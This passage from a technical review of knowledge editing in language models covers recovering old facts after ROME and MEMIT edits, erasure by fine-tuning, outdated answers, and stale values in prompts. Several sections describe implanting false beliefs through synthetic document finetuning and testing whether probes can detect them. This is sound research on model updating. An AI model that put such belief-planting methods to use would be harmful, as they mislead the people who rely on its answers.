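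As with the masks, a matching top prediction doesn't always mean the fact was recovered. Another result in the same study also makes the 80.07% hard to interpret. Unedited Llama 3 began its reply with the correct answer on 29.1% of the prompts without a prefix and on 71.8% with the prefix trained on MEMIT edits, so the prefix must have changed the first word in at least 43% of cases. Yet with the same prefix, the edited model's top prediction reportedly matched the unedited model's prefix-free one in 84% of cases. If the edited model responds to the prefix as the unedited one does, and both tests used the same prompts, the match should be no higher than about 57%. The tests may have used different prompts, but until that is clear, the 80.07% shouldn't be read as the share of old facts that the edited models still know.

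### How the prefix gets around an edit

In MEMIT-edited models, the study measured the size of the edit's contribution, ‖ΔWk‖, where ΔW is the edit's change to a weight matrix and k is the key for the subject. The prefix reduced this contribution by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. Since the weights had not changed, the prefix must have reduced the contribution by changing the key.

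In the two-dimensional example from the section on replacement, shifting the Space Needle's key to (1, 0.5) produced a tie between Seattle and Paris. A prefix that shifts the key further, to (1, 0.8), puts Seattle ahead:

| Key | Original matrix | Edit's contribution | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | Paris |
| (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | Seattle |

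With the learned prefix, the edit's contribution shrinks by 80%, about as much as in GPT-2 XL, and the model answers "Seattle" again. That answer came from the edited matrix, so a learned prefix can restore old answers even when no other layer stores a second copy of the fact.

Weakening the edit can't fully explain why the old answer returns, though. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* found that the edit's contribution shrank about as much when the prefix failed to restore the old answer as when it succeeded. With the prefix, the old answer's final log-probability was also higher than in the unedited model, whereas neutralizing the edit would only have returned it to that model's level.

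### Better recall without any edit

The researchers also added the prefixes to models that nobody had edited. Average factual recall, as graded by a judge model, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. These models had no edit to undo, so the prefixes must do something more general than reveal what an edit has hidden. The masks, by contrast, mostly lowered recall in unedited models.

Models may store many facts that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. If so, the prefix may help with any fact that is hard to retrieve, whether because of an edit or a weak memory. Part of the gain may also come from training the model to answer immediately. A prompt such as "Koke plays as" can continue in many ways, but the answer came first in all 1,000 training examples. The share of replies that began with the correct answer rose from 21.1% to 50.9%, a larger increase than in the share that the judge marked as containing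 the correct answer anywhere.

The prefix could also learn to guess. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied this problem in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They trained a few vectors to serve as a prompt for each type of fact, such as a person's place of birth, and tested them on other facts of the same type. BERT's accuracy rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6% with the trained ones.

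But a simple statistical classifier, trained on the same facts without a language model, got 24.6% right. It had learned, for example, that organizations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. The learned vectors even produced some correct answers from a version of BERT with random weights, which can't have stored any facts.

Zhong and colleagues then set aside every fact they could predict from the training examples alone. On the remaining facts, learned prompts still raised accuracy from 24.3% to 33.0%. The prompts therefore seem to bring out some real knowledge as well as some guesses, though the researchers caution that they can't rule out subtler patterns in the training examples.

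Some of MEMENTO's test questions are also easy to guess, such as who makes the Boeing KC-46 or the Dodge Monaco. If an edit replaces Boeing with another company and the prefix favors names in the question, "Boeing" will return whether or not the model still has the fact. Training the prefix on a model with random weights, as Zhong and colleagues did, would show how many recoveries come from such patterns.

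The comparison with unedited models supports a firmer conclusion, that the edit left most of the old knowledge in place. When the researchers gave the same prefix to an edited model and its unedited original, the final-layer vectors at the end of the prompt were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 to 0.993. Without the prefix, the similarity was 0.66 to 0.80. The prefix makes the edited model process the question almost as if the edit had never happened, so it can probably draw out the same knowledge from both models. The comparison is not evidence that the prefix detects a trace specific to edits.

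### What happens when later training removes an edit

If an edit only suppresses an old fact, later training that damages the edit should bring the fact back. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this with 50 facts that each model knew well. After editing these facts, they trained the models on other tasks, leaving out training text that shared keywords with the edited facts.

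After Llama 3 8B was edited and then trained to follow instructions, it still gave the new answer for 37.4% of the facts edited with ROME, 63.4% of those edited by fine-tuning one layer, and 81.5% of those edited with MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. The models kept about 82% of a separate set of facts from their original training, so only MALMEN's edits lasted as well as those facts. Each method was tested on 50 facts, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

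In a much larger study, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (first released in 2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. On zsRE, later training lowered the success rate of edits by an average of 16% of its previous value in GPT-J, 40% in Llama 2 and 41% in GPT-2 XL. According to the study, the largest share of successful edits that later failed was 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J.

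That last figure doesn't fit the study's other results. In the same test, the success rate fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, which would require at least 44% of the successful edits to fail. With another training method, the success rate fell by 66 points while the reported share of failed edits was zero. The two measures can't have been calculated from the same replies in the same way, so the exact number of lost edits is uncertain, although many were lost in both studies.

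When a model loses an edit, the old answer usually doesn't return. Wen and Zhang tracked the next-word probabilities of GPT-2 XL while they trained it on ordinary web text. Before editing, the model completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with Microsoft at 25.8% and Nokia at 20.1%. A ROME edit raised Apple to 99.2%. After two passes through the training text, the most probable answers were Intel at 24.7%, Nokia at 14.7% and Google at 8%. Microsoft was not among the top three at any point after the edit. Averaged over all 50 facts, the probability lost by the edited answer also went mostly to related wrong answers, and the old answer's probability stayed low.

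The examples from Cheng and colleagues are more varied. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after further training the model answered London. Another changed the origin of the television program *Savdhaan India @ 11* from India to Poland, and here the old answer came back. But "India" is in the program's name, so the model could have taken it from the question. When the model lost an edit about the family to which Ramalinaceae belongs, it repeated the name it was asked about, "Ramalinaceae".

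Cheng and colleagues' CounterFact results seem to suggest that the old answer does return. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 2 assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.10% of cases, and LoRA training reduced this to 52.40%. The old answer was therefore again at least as probable as the new one in nearly half the cases. But this measure compares only those two answers, so if the new answer's probability falls sharply, the old one can become the more probable of the two without becoming more likely to appear in a reply.

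Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the previous fact. Their results fit the replacement view better than those of any other test in this section, but they could also occur without erasure. In the two-dimensional example, the edit removes support for Seattle and adds support for Paris. Later training could stop the model from using the added support for Paris without restoring the support for Seattle. Neither city would then have much support, and the model could give a common answer such as London instead.

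Masks have also put the old answer ahead of the new one in most ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the same method and model in which the old answer "Microsoft" did not return. A method designed to restore the old answer may therefore succeed even when ordinary training doesn't. Ordinary training sometimes restores old answers too, as it did in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

### What a recovered answer proves

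A model can recover the old answer from the prompt, as when a sentence about basketball precedes a question about Jordan's sport. It can also guess the answer, as with the Boeing KC-46, whose name includes its maker. If an experiment rules out both, the information must still be in the model's weights, so the edit didn't fully erase it. Results with the learned prefix come close to proving this for at least some facts.

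Recovering the old answer with a prefix doesn't prove that the weights contain the old fact in its original form, or show which layer holds it. It also can't distinguish suppression from competition. The prefix might disable a signal that suppresses the old answer, or it might add support to the weaker of two competing answers, and the model would output the old answer, Cook, in either case.

Failure to recover an answer proves even less. Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had left alone. The share of edits for which the model preferred the new answer fell from 100% to 60.3%, although every weight that the edits had changed was still the same. The new facts were still written in those layers, but the rest of the model no longer used them as before. An old fact could become just as inaccessible without being erased. (In GPT-2 XL, Wen and Zhang found that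 training layers far from a single edited layer mostly preserved the edit, so the effect may depend on the model or the number of edits.)

Researchers could separate stored facts from guesses by using invented facts instead of real ones. They would teach only one of two copies of a model that a made-up metal melts at a certain temperature. They would then edit both copies to give a different temperature and apply the same prefix to each. Suppose that over many such facts, the prefix brings out the first temperature in 60% of cases in the copy that learned it and 5% in the copy that never did. The 55-point difference would come from what the first copy had kept from its training, because the copies were otherwise the same.

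## Whether the new fact governs related questions

If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in London, the model should also stop saying that the tower is in France. Asking which country the tower is in tests whether the model applies the new fact to a question that wasn't part of the edit. Tests that use masks, prefixes or later training check whether the old answer to the edited question can return.

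A model may infer the tower's country from its city, in which case an edit to the city should carry over. Or it may have learned that the tower is in France as a separate fact, from many repetitions in its training data, and the edit doesn't change that fact. The replacement view predicts the right answer only in the first case. An old answer to a related question therefore doesn't refute that view, though it does show how little replacing a single fact can achieve.

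On the suppression view, the edit adds a signal that is strongest when a prompt resembles the edited one. If a related question doesn't trigger the signal, the model should answer "France". If it does, the model may give the edit's own answer and name London as the country. On the competition view, "France" and "England" are rival answers with their own margin. The update carries over only as far as it also shifts that margin in favor of "England", so training on varied text about the change should work better than training on a single sentence.

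### The outdated issue

Sun and colleagues named this failure the *outdated issue*. They tested GPT-J on zsRE questions that are one reasoning step away from an edited fact. The table shows how often the model's reply exactly matched the correct answer, and what share of its tokens came from the unedited model's reply ("France") or from the edit ("London"). The last two rows use IKE, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt along with examples of other edits.

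| Update | Edited question correct | Related question correct | Outdated tokens | Tokens from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.10% | 0.00% | 48.83% | 1.28% |
| MEMIT | 98.07% | 1.35% | 30.35% | 9.82% |
| ROME | 99.13% | 2.70% | 15.62% | 21.80% |
| Fact in the prompt (IKE) | 99.71% | 3.57% | 12.41% | 25.80% |
| Fact in the prompt, with DISCO | 97.59% | 11.39% | 11.58% | 13.78% |

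Fine-tuning has the highest rate of outdated tokens, but mainly because the training failed. The model almost never gave the new answer even to the edited question, so it had no new fact to reason from. MEMIT is a better example of the outdated issue, since its edits nearly always worked on the edited question, but 30.35% of the tokens in its answers to related questions were still outdated.

ROME and IKE produced far fewer outdated tokens than MEMIT, but more tokens copied from the edit. The two kinds of error add up to 40.2% for MEMIT, 37.4% for ROME and 38.2% for IKE, so the methods differ mostly in which wrong answer the model gives. A low outdated-answer rate on related questions can simply mean that the model repeats the edit instead, for example by answering "London" when asked for a country.

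Both errors fit the suppression view, but IKE produces them without changing any weights, so they can't be specific to weight edits. The exact-match scores also fail to count correct replies such as "It is in England".

### Amplifying the effect of an update

Sun and colleagues noticed that an update changed the model's probabilities less on related questions than on the edited question. The methods that changed them least also left the most outdated tokens. Their remedy, DISCO, therefore exaggerates whatever change the update has made. For each possible next token t, it computes

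Δ(t) = P(t | updated model) − P(t | original model)

score(t) = P(t | updated model) + αΔ(t)

and picks the token with the highest score. They set α to 1, which doubles the effect of the update. DISCO also sets Δ to zero if it would raise the score of a token from the original model's reply or from the edit. Here is an invented example for the tower's country:

| Next token | Original model | Updated model | Δ | Score |
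|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| England | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.45 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10, set to 0 | 0.15 |

The updated model would have answered "France", but with DISCO it answers "England".

In Llama 2 7B, DISCO raised exact matches on related questions from 10.90% to 33.46%. Outdated tokens fell from 8.23% to 5.78%, and tokens from the edit fell from 17.64% to 6.09%. Although Sun and colleagues designed DISCO to address outdated answers, it did more to stop the model from repeating the edit. On CounterFact, outdated tokens fell only from 37.49% to 36.34%. No reply to a related question there exactly matched the correct answer, with or without DISCO.

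The method also requires running the original model alongside the updated one and having the original model's full reply in advance to determine which tokens to hold back. That is reasonable in an experiment but adds a lot of extra computation in a product.

Δ was positive for about 94.5% of the correct answers in Llama 2, so the update nearly always moved the model toward the right answer, though the old answer often stayed ahead. This is what the competition view predicts. But DISCO's updates are text in the prompt, which leaves the old fact in the weights, so the result can't show what would remain in the weights after an edit.

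### Training on the consequences of a change

A more direct approach is to train the model to use the new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* starts with a short story about each change, such as McDonald's appointing an invented chief executive, Robert Sterling. The model generates related facts it learned earlier, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that require both the new fact and a related one, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. A second copy, which usually doesn't get the story, is trained to match the first copy's probabilities.

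The researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B with realistic changes of officeholders, chief executives and headquarters, using invented people as the new officeholders. Without written reasoning, the model gave these results:

| Method | Reworded questions about the new fact | Questions that build on one new fact | Questions that combine two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
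| MEMIT | 61.7% | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Two-copy training on direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Two-copy training on questions that use the fact | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

All three locate-and-edit methods succeeded on at least 90% of direct questions in their original wording, but the model could hardly use the new facts for anything else. Rewording the questions explains some of the failures, but not a drop to 3% or 4%.

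The researchers argue that updating knowledge depends more on reasoning than on memorizing, but their results only partly support this. For questions that build on one new fact, ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions reached 86.5%, so most of the gain over the locate-and-edit methods came without any training in reasoning. The method's training questions mattered more when the model had to combine several new facts. They also mattered more for invented changes to real facts, where the method beat the best alternative by about 90% on average. The study scores replies only as right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how many of the errors were old answers.

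### Testing an implanted fact more deeply

A model could pass such tests and still drop the new fact when someone challenges it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted claim works like something the model learned in its original training. They used 24 false claims in four classes:

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
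|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

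For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. They then implanted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence edits. For synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and trained an adapter on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

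Researchers tested how far a claim carried over by giving the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A judge model decided whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true fact better, and they excluded replies that fitted both.

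Models usually applied the claim to related questions after prompting or synthetic document finetuning, except for some egregiously false claims. The false law of gravity even affected an estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. This test puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it links a subject to a short object and was not built for paragraphs of description. Still, giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

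Synthetic document finetuning was better than prompting at making the model keep a false claim when researchers challenged it. In one test, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In others, they asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit answered that the amendment had failed. The model trained on synthetic documents still answered that it had passed, by 52% to 48%.

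Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but labeled it false when asked to find errors in a text. A test with only one of these tasks would have counted the update as either a complete success or a failure, depending on the task.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the implanted claim and the true one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice and then settled on 450°F. The old answer was evidently still available to it, although the training documents may also have mentioned 350°F. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the models abandoned the implanted claim much more often. But a false search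 result also changed the answers of unedited models, so this sensitivity isn't specific to implanted facts.

### Whether the model represents the claim as true

The researchers also used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained a probe to tell true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or synthetic document finetuning, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

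In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. When the facts had been implanted through synthetic document finetuning, the probe missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It detected most of the other false claims.

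Detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model treats it as false. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of this style. The failure to detect the claims about later events is also less impressive than it seems, because unedited models already leaned toward many of these claims and the training had little to change. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, were surprising, and the false claim was often that they hadn't happened.

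### Why varied documents help

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of different prompts used to generate the training documents while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. With the fewest prompts, the documents only reworded the original description. More variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on the indirect tasks, as the competition view predicts. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that later training on varied examples did much less damage to the model's knowledge of earlier facts than training on repeated statements.

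Training also worked better when the unedited model gave the false claim a higher probability relative to the true fact. This relative probability explained close to 60% of the variation across the 24 claims on most measures. This too fits the idea that an update has to overcome the old answer's existing margin. But a suppressing signal might also need to be stronger when the old answer is stronger, so the result doesn't rule out suppression.

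A real change such as Ternus's appointment should be among the easier cases. It is plausible, and older articles that name Cook don't contradict it if the model accounts for their dates. Synthetic document finetuning is therefore a promising way to get a model to apply such a change to related questions, though these experiments tested it on false claims, not real changes.

The method can also make a new fact too prominent. One model, trained on a false account of how US regulators approved the ALS drug Relyvrio, brought up the drug when asked about choosing a career in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to produce. The model then learned to bring up the subject mainly when the marker was present.

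### One model for many facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They generated about 10,000 false facts, with 200 to 500 documents for each, and trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, each placed after a tag stating the relevant fact. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge.

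They tested the model on facts it had never seen in training. Their *belief rate* is the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The low starting figure understates how often the original model followed the facts. When it followed one, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, which counts as a failure here. But "According to the information provided, John Ternus" would be a good answer for someone asking who runs Apple. The improvement in belief rate therefore overstates how much this training would reduce outdated answers.

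On indirect questions about consequences and estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except on facts about events after its training data ended. It did worse when a user pushed back or when a question assumed the true fact. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning their source, which raised the belief rate further. They caution that this trained the model on what they were measuring.

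They also measured how strongly the model's middle layers pointed toward words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. The signal was strong in the original model when it processed a false fact, and close to zero in the trained model. However, the original model was processing replies that the trained model had written and that it would not have given itself, which may explain part of the difference.

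The model trained this way kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while models trained separately on documents about a single false fact lost much of it.

### Questions about earlier dates

The tests so far reward a model for using the new fact wherever it is relevant, but some related questions still call for the old answer. Even after an update, a model should answer "Tim Cook" when asked who ran Apple in 2020.

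In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a test called AToKE to study this problem. They collected 8,820 sequences of dated facts from YAGO, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia. One sequence lists Barack Obama as US president from 2009 to 2017, Donald Trump from 2017 to 2021 and Joe Biden from 2021. For each sequence, they found the latest fact that GPT-J could recall and edited the model to give the next one. They also added an invented successor to the end of each sequence so that there was always something to update.

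After editing a model to replace Obama with Trump as president, researchers ask it who is president now, who held the office from 2017 to 2021, who held it from 2009 to 2017, and who served in the previous term. The correct answer to the last two questions is still Obama.

After ROME and MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to nearly all dated questions about the new period. On dated questions about the old period, it was right only 2.4% of the time after ROME edits and 2.2% after MEMIT edits. Yin and colleagues included dates in the statements used for editing, so missing dates don't explain the errors.

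A likely reason is that ROME changes what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject, here "the United States". GPT-J processes text from left to right, so if the dates come later in the question, they can't affect what it retrieves at that point. The edit then applies to every period. This would happen whether the edit had erased the Obama answer or only suppressed it.

Some of these failures may have existed before the edits. Yin and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J could recall, but they don't report how well the unedited model answered the dated questions. In a later study on the same test, an unedited Llama model answered only 17.9% of the dated questions about old facts.

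Their remedy, METO, edits the old and the new fact together, each with its dates, and trains the model to supply those dates. METO raised accuracy on dated questions about old facts to 20.3% with ROME and 30.3% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, accuracy on the new facts fell from 99.7% to 86.4%.

### Training a model on both periods

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, got much better results by training on both the old fact and the new one. For each of 8,819 changes, they wrote sentences about both facts, with dates and words such as "previous". They generated paraphrases and questions from these sentences, trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, and then added preference training. The table compares their results with those of Yin and colleagues.

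| Model and update | New fact, dated question | New fact, no dates | Old fact, dated question | Old fact, no dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 100.0% | 81.6% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.7% | 75.3% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT with METO | 86.4% | 74.1% | 30.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1, no update | 3.8% | 1.1% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1, continued training | 90.5% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 97.4% |
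| Same, then standard DPO | 60.8% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| Same, then style-debiased DPO | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 99.8% |

After continued training alone, the model could answer most questions about both periods. Standard DPO then made the model worse overall. In each training pair, the preferred reply was the recorded answer and the rejected one was the model's own reply to the same question. But 85.2% of the model's own replies were already correct and differed from the recorded answer only in style. Standard DPO trained the model away from these replies too, and from the knowledge they contained.

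Yamamoto and Kawahara solved this by reversing the preference in pairs whose rejected reply was correct. If p is the share of pairs whose rejected reply is wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight p/(1 − p), here 0.148/0.852, or about 0.17. In 1,000 pairs, 148 push toward the style of the recorded answers with a weight of 1, and 852 push away from it with a weight of 0.17. The effects on style cancel out, which leaves mainly the difference in facts. This cancellation is guaranteed only at the start of training, but the gain was large in practice.

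The comparison with ROME and MEMIT is not fair, because the models are different and the Llama model had seen questions about the old facts during its training. Its 95.4% therefore measures how well it picks the right fact for a period after learning both, not how much of its original knowledge survived. All these results also come from a single training run. Even so, they show that a model's weights can hold both an old and a new answer, and that a date in the question can determine which one the model gives.

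CoRSA, Nguyen and colleagues' method, always treats the old answer as the rejected reply. If its training questions carry no dates, it could also make the model less likely to give the old answer to questions about the past.

### Training the answer to switch at the date of change

In both AToKE studies, dates or words such as "previous" indicated which period the question was about. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, wanted a model to choose between two stored answers without any such text. In their example, a user prefers Boston and later prefers Seattle. The researchers stored such facts in an adapter for a small Qwen model. They supplied the time of the question as 31 numbers that adjusted the activity of nearly every layer.

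They trained the margin m to go from negative to positive at the date of the change:

L = max(0, μ + m(before)) + max(0, μ − m(after))

This loss is zero only when the old answer leads by at least μ before the change and the new answer leads by at least μ after it. Suppose μ is 1, the old answer leads by 2 before the change, and the new answer leads by 0.4 after it. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.6, so training keeps raising the new answer's lead at the later time.

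This worked well for times used in training. On 100 changed facts, the model preferred the new answer for times after the change in 94.8% of cases and the old answer for times before it in 99%. However, the model also received a code that tracked the order in which the facts were written. This code could change along with the time, so it may have revealed part of the answer.

The researchers then kept the code fixed and asked questions when the relevant fact was seven days old, having excluded ages of five to nine days from training. The model now had to write the correct answer both before and after the change. It failed on all 62 pairs of questions. The same base model without an adapter got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 when a search supplied four dated records.

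Writing an answer is harder than preferring one of two, which accounts for some of the drop. In an earlier experiment with the code fixed, a keyword search found both correct answers in 40% of pairs at trained times and 18% at seven days, but most of the seven-day matches were wrong when read in full. The adapter had probably learned which answer to favor at particular times without learning a general rule for when each fact applies. Siavoshian and colleagues tested only one excluded age and used invented facts, so other training might still produce such a rule.

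### Why erasing the old fact is often the wrong goal

Yin and colleagues distinguish correcting a fact from updating it. After a correction, such as Alaska's move from 16th to 17th place, the old answer can be erased from a model without harm. Ternus's appointment is an update. Erasing Cook's name would prevent one outdated answer but cause many wrong ones, because a model still needs the name to answer questions about earlier years or about Ternus's predecessor.

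For changes of this kind, the model should keep the old fact, connect it with the right period, and use the new one when a question is about the present. An update is therefore not necessarily bad if researchers can still recover the old answer with a mask or a learned prefix. Replacing the old fact entirely would be a defect, even if it produced an outdated-answer rate of zero.

Most editing tests can't detect whether a method has erased the old fact instead of moving it into the past. CounterFact's invented changes have no dates, so both kinds of method can score equally well. A test of real updates should therefore ask about both periods and count the old answer as outdated only where it is no longer correct. By that standard, ROME only partly succeeds in AToKE, because it scores near-perfectly on new facts but the edited model can almost never name the previous officeholder.

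## Old answers when the update is in the prompt

When the update is in the prompt, the model has the new fact in its input as it answers, and there is no edit to undo or added signal to disable. It may still give the old answer, often from older text in the same prompt.

### A variable that changes several times

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a list that assigns a new number to one variable several times, with unrelated lines in between, and asked for the variable's latest value. They call it *stale binding* when the model answers with an earlier value of that variable.

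Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost always right when the variable was assigned only one value. With two old values in the prompt, its accuracy was 91% in 20-line prompts and 70% in 80-line prompts. With eight old values, it was 51% and 38%. Longer prompts made the problem worse, but length alone did not cause it. In 331 of the 333 failures, the model gave an old value of the variable, and in the other two it gave another number from the prompt.

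When the model gave an old answer, it most often gave the most recent one. With eight old values in the prompt, the most recent made up 44% of the old answers, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The model never returned the first value. If a prompt listed Steve Jobs, Tim Cook and John Ternus as successive chief executives of Apple, the model would therefore probably give "Cook" as a wrong answer much more often than "Jobs".

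Larger models handle more changes. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o gave an old value in 7 of 50 prompts and Qwen2.5-72B in 11. With 256 old values spread over a long conversation, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length before answering, got all 36 right. Reasoning models now seem to make this mistake rarely when the prompt states the latest value outright.

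Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 783 questions about changing preferences from another test, ICF-Bench. Its accuracy was 69.3% in free answers and 70.9% in multiple choice, but old preferences made up 82.1% of the errors in free answers and only 29.4% in multiple choice. As a share of all questions, that is about 25% and 9%. (GPT-4o labeled most of the free answers. If 20 of its labels were wrong, the 82.1% could be anywhere from 73.8% to 90.4%.)

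The forced choice that Kim and colleagues used had the opposite effect, because it offered no wrong answer except the old one.

### Long logs that require calculation

Guo and colleagues also tested stronger models on logs from an imaginary warehouse or software release system. Each log has 2,048 operations that move identifiers among 16 slots, and the model has to say which identifier ends up in a given slot. Operations marked as aborted or as belonging to a test area don't count.

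OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 incorrectly, and reached its output limit before answering the other 9. Both models got all 40 right when given a plain list of the final contents instead of the log.

The researchers present these results as update failures in leading models. But unlike in the simpler task, the slot's current contents never appear in the log, so the model has to work them out through a long chain of moves. In one failure, Opus 4.8 traced 210 moves correctly and then got one wrong, which is a calculation error.

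All 13 of Opus 4.8's wrong answers named an earlier occupant of the slot, but this is weak evidence of stale binding. The 16 identifiers move around for so long that nearly all of them will have been in the slot at some point, so even a random guess would usually name an earlier occupant.

In another test, models had to choose bookings or schedules after up to 96 changes to the requirements of several projects. Four reasoning models each found the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining replies were missing, incomplete or in a form the scoring program couldn't read, so none clearly relied on an outdated requirement.

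### Whether the current value is still available

To find out why models give old values, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 471 of them and an old one in 589.

The researchers then trained a probe to identify the current value, out of 21 possible values, from the model's last-layer vector at the point where the answer begins. They always tested it on dialogues left out of its training. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. With shuffled labels, the probability was 3.2% to 6.4%.

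The researchers conclude that the model still had the current value but failed to select it. The probe's score was about seven points lower on these failures than on correct answers, so the signal was only slightly weaker. They acknowledge, however, that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

They also measured what share of the attention on old and current values went to the old ones:

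ρ = A(old) / (A(old) + A(current))

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so there may be no difference. The researchers call the priority given to old values *attention drift*. Five models shifted attention toward old values compared with equally long prompts without a conflicting update, but they often still answered correctly despite this drift.

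Part of the 19.4-point difference may come from an extra mention of an old preference in half of the dialogues. In that half, the user later mentions "still thinking about" the old preference when comparing options, which a reader could take as renewed interest. Qwen gave 507 of its 589 old answers in that half and 396 of its 471 correct answers in the other. The researchers adjusted the comparison only for prompt length.

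Changing the sentence to say that the old preference was no longer current cut Qwen's rate of old answers in that half from 84.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's from 19.0% to zero. Moving this clearer sentence closer to the question raised Qwen's rate from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o's stayed at zero. Ambiguous wording explains much of the original result, but a small model can also pick a value explicitly marked as obsolete in the prompt.

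### Replacing parts of a failed run

For a causal test, Guo and colleagues took 120 of the number lists on which Qwen had failed and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments. The same numbers remained in the same places, but they were no longer old values of the variable in the question, and the model now answered correctly. The researchers then copied parts of each successful run into the failed one. If g is the score of the current value minus that of the old one, the recovery is

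R = 100 × (g(replaced) − g(failed)) / (g(successful) − g(failed))

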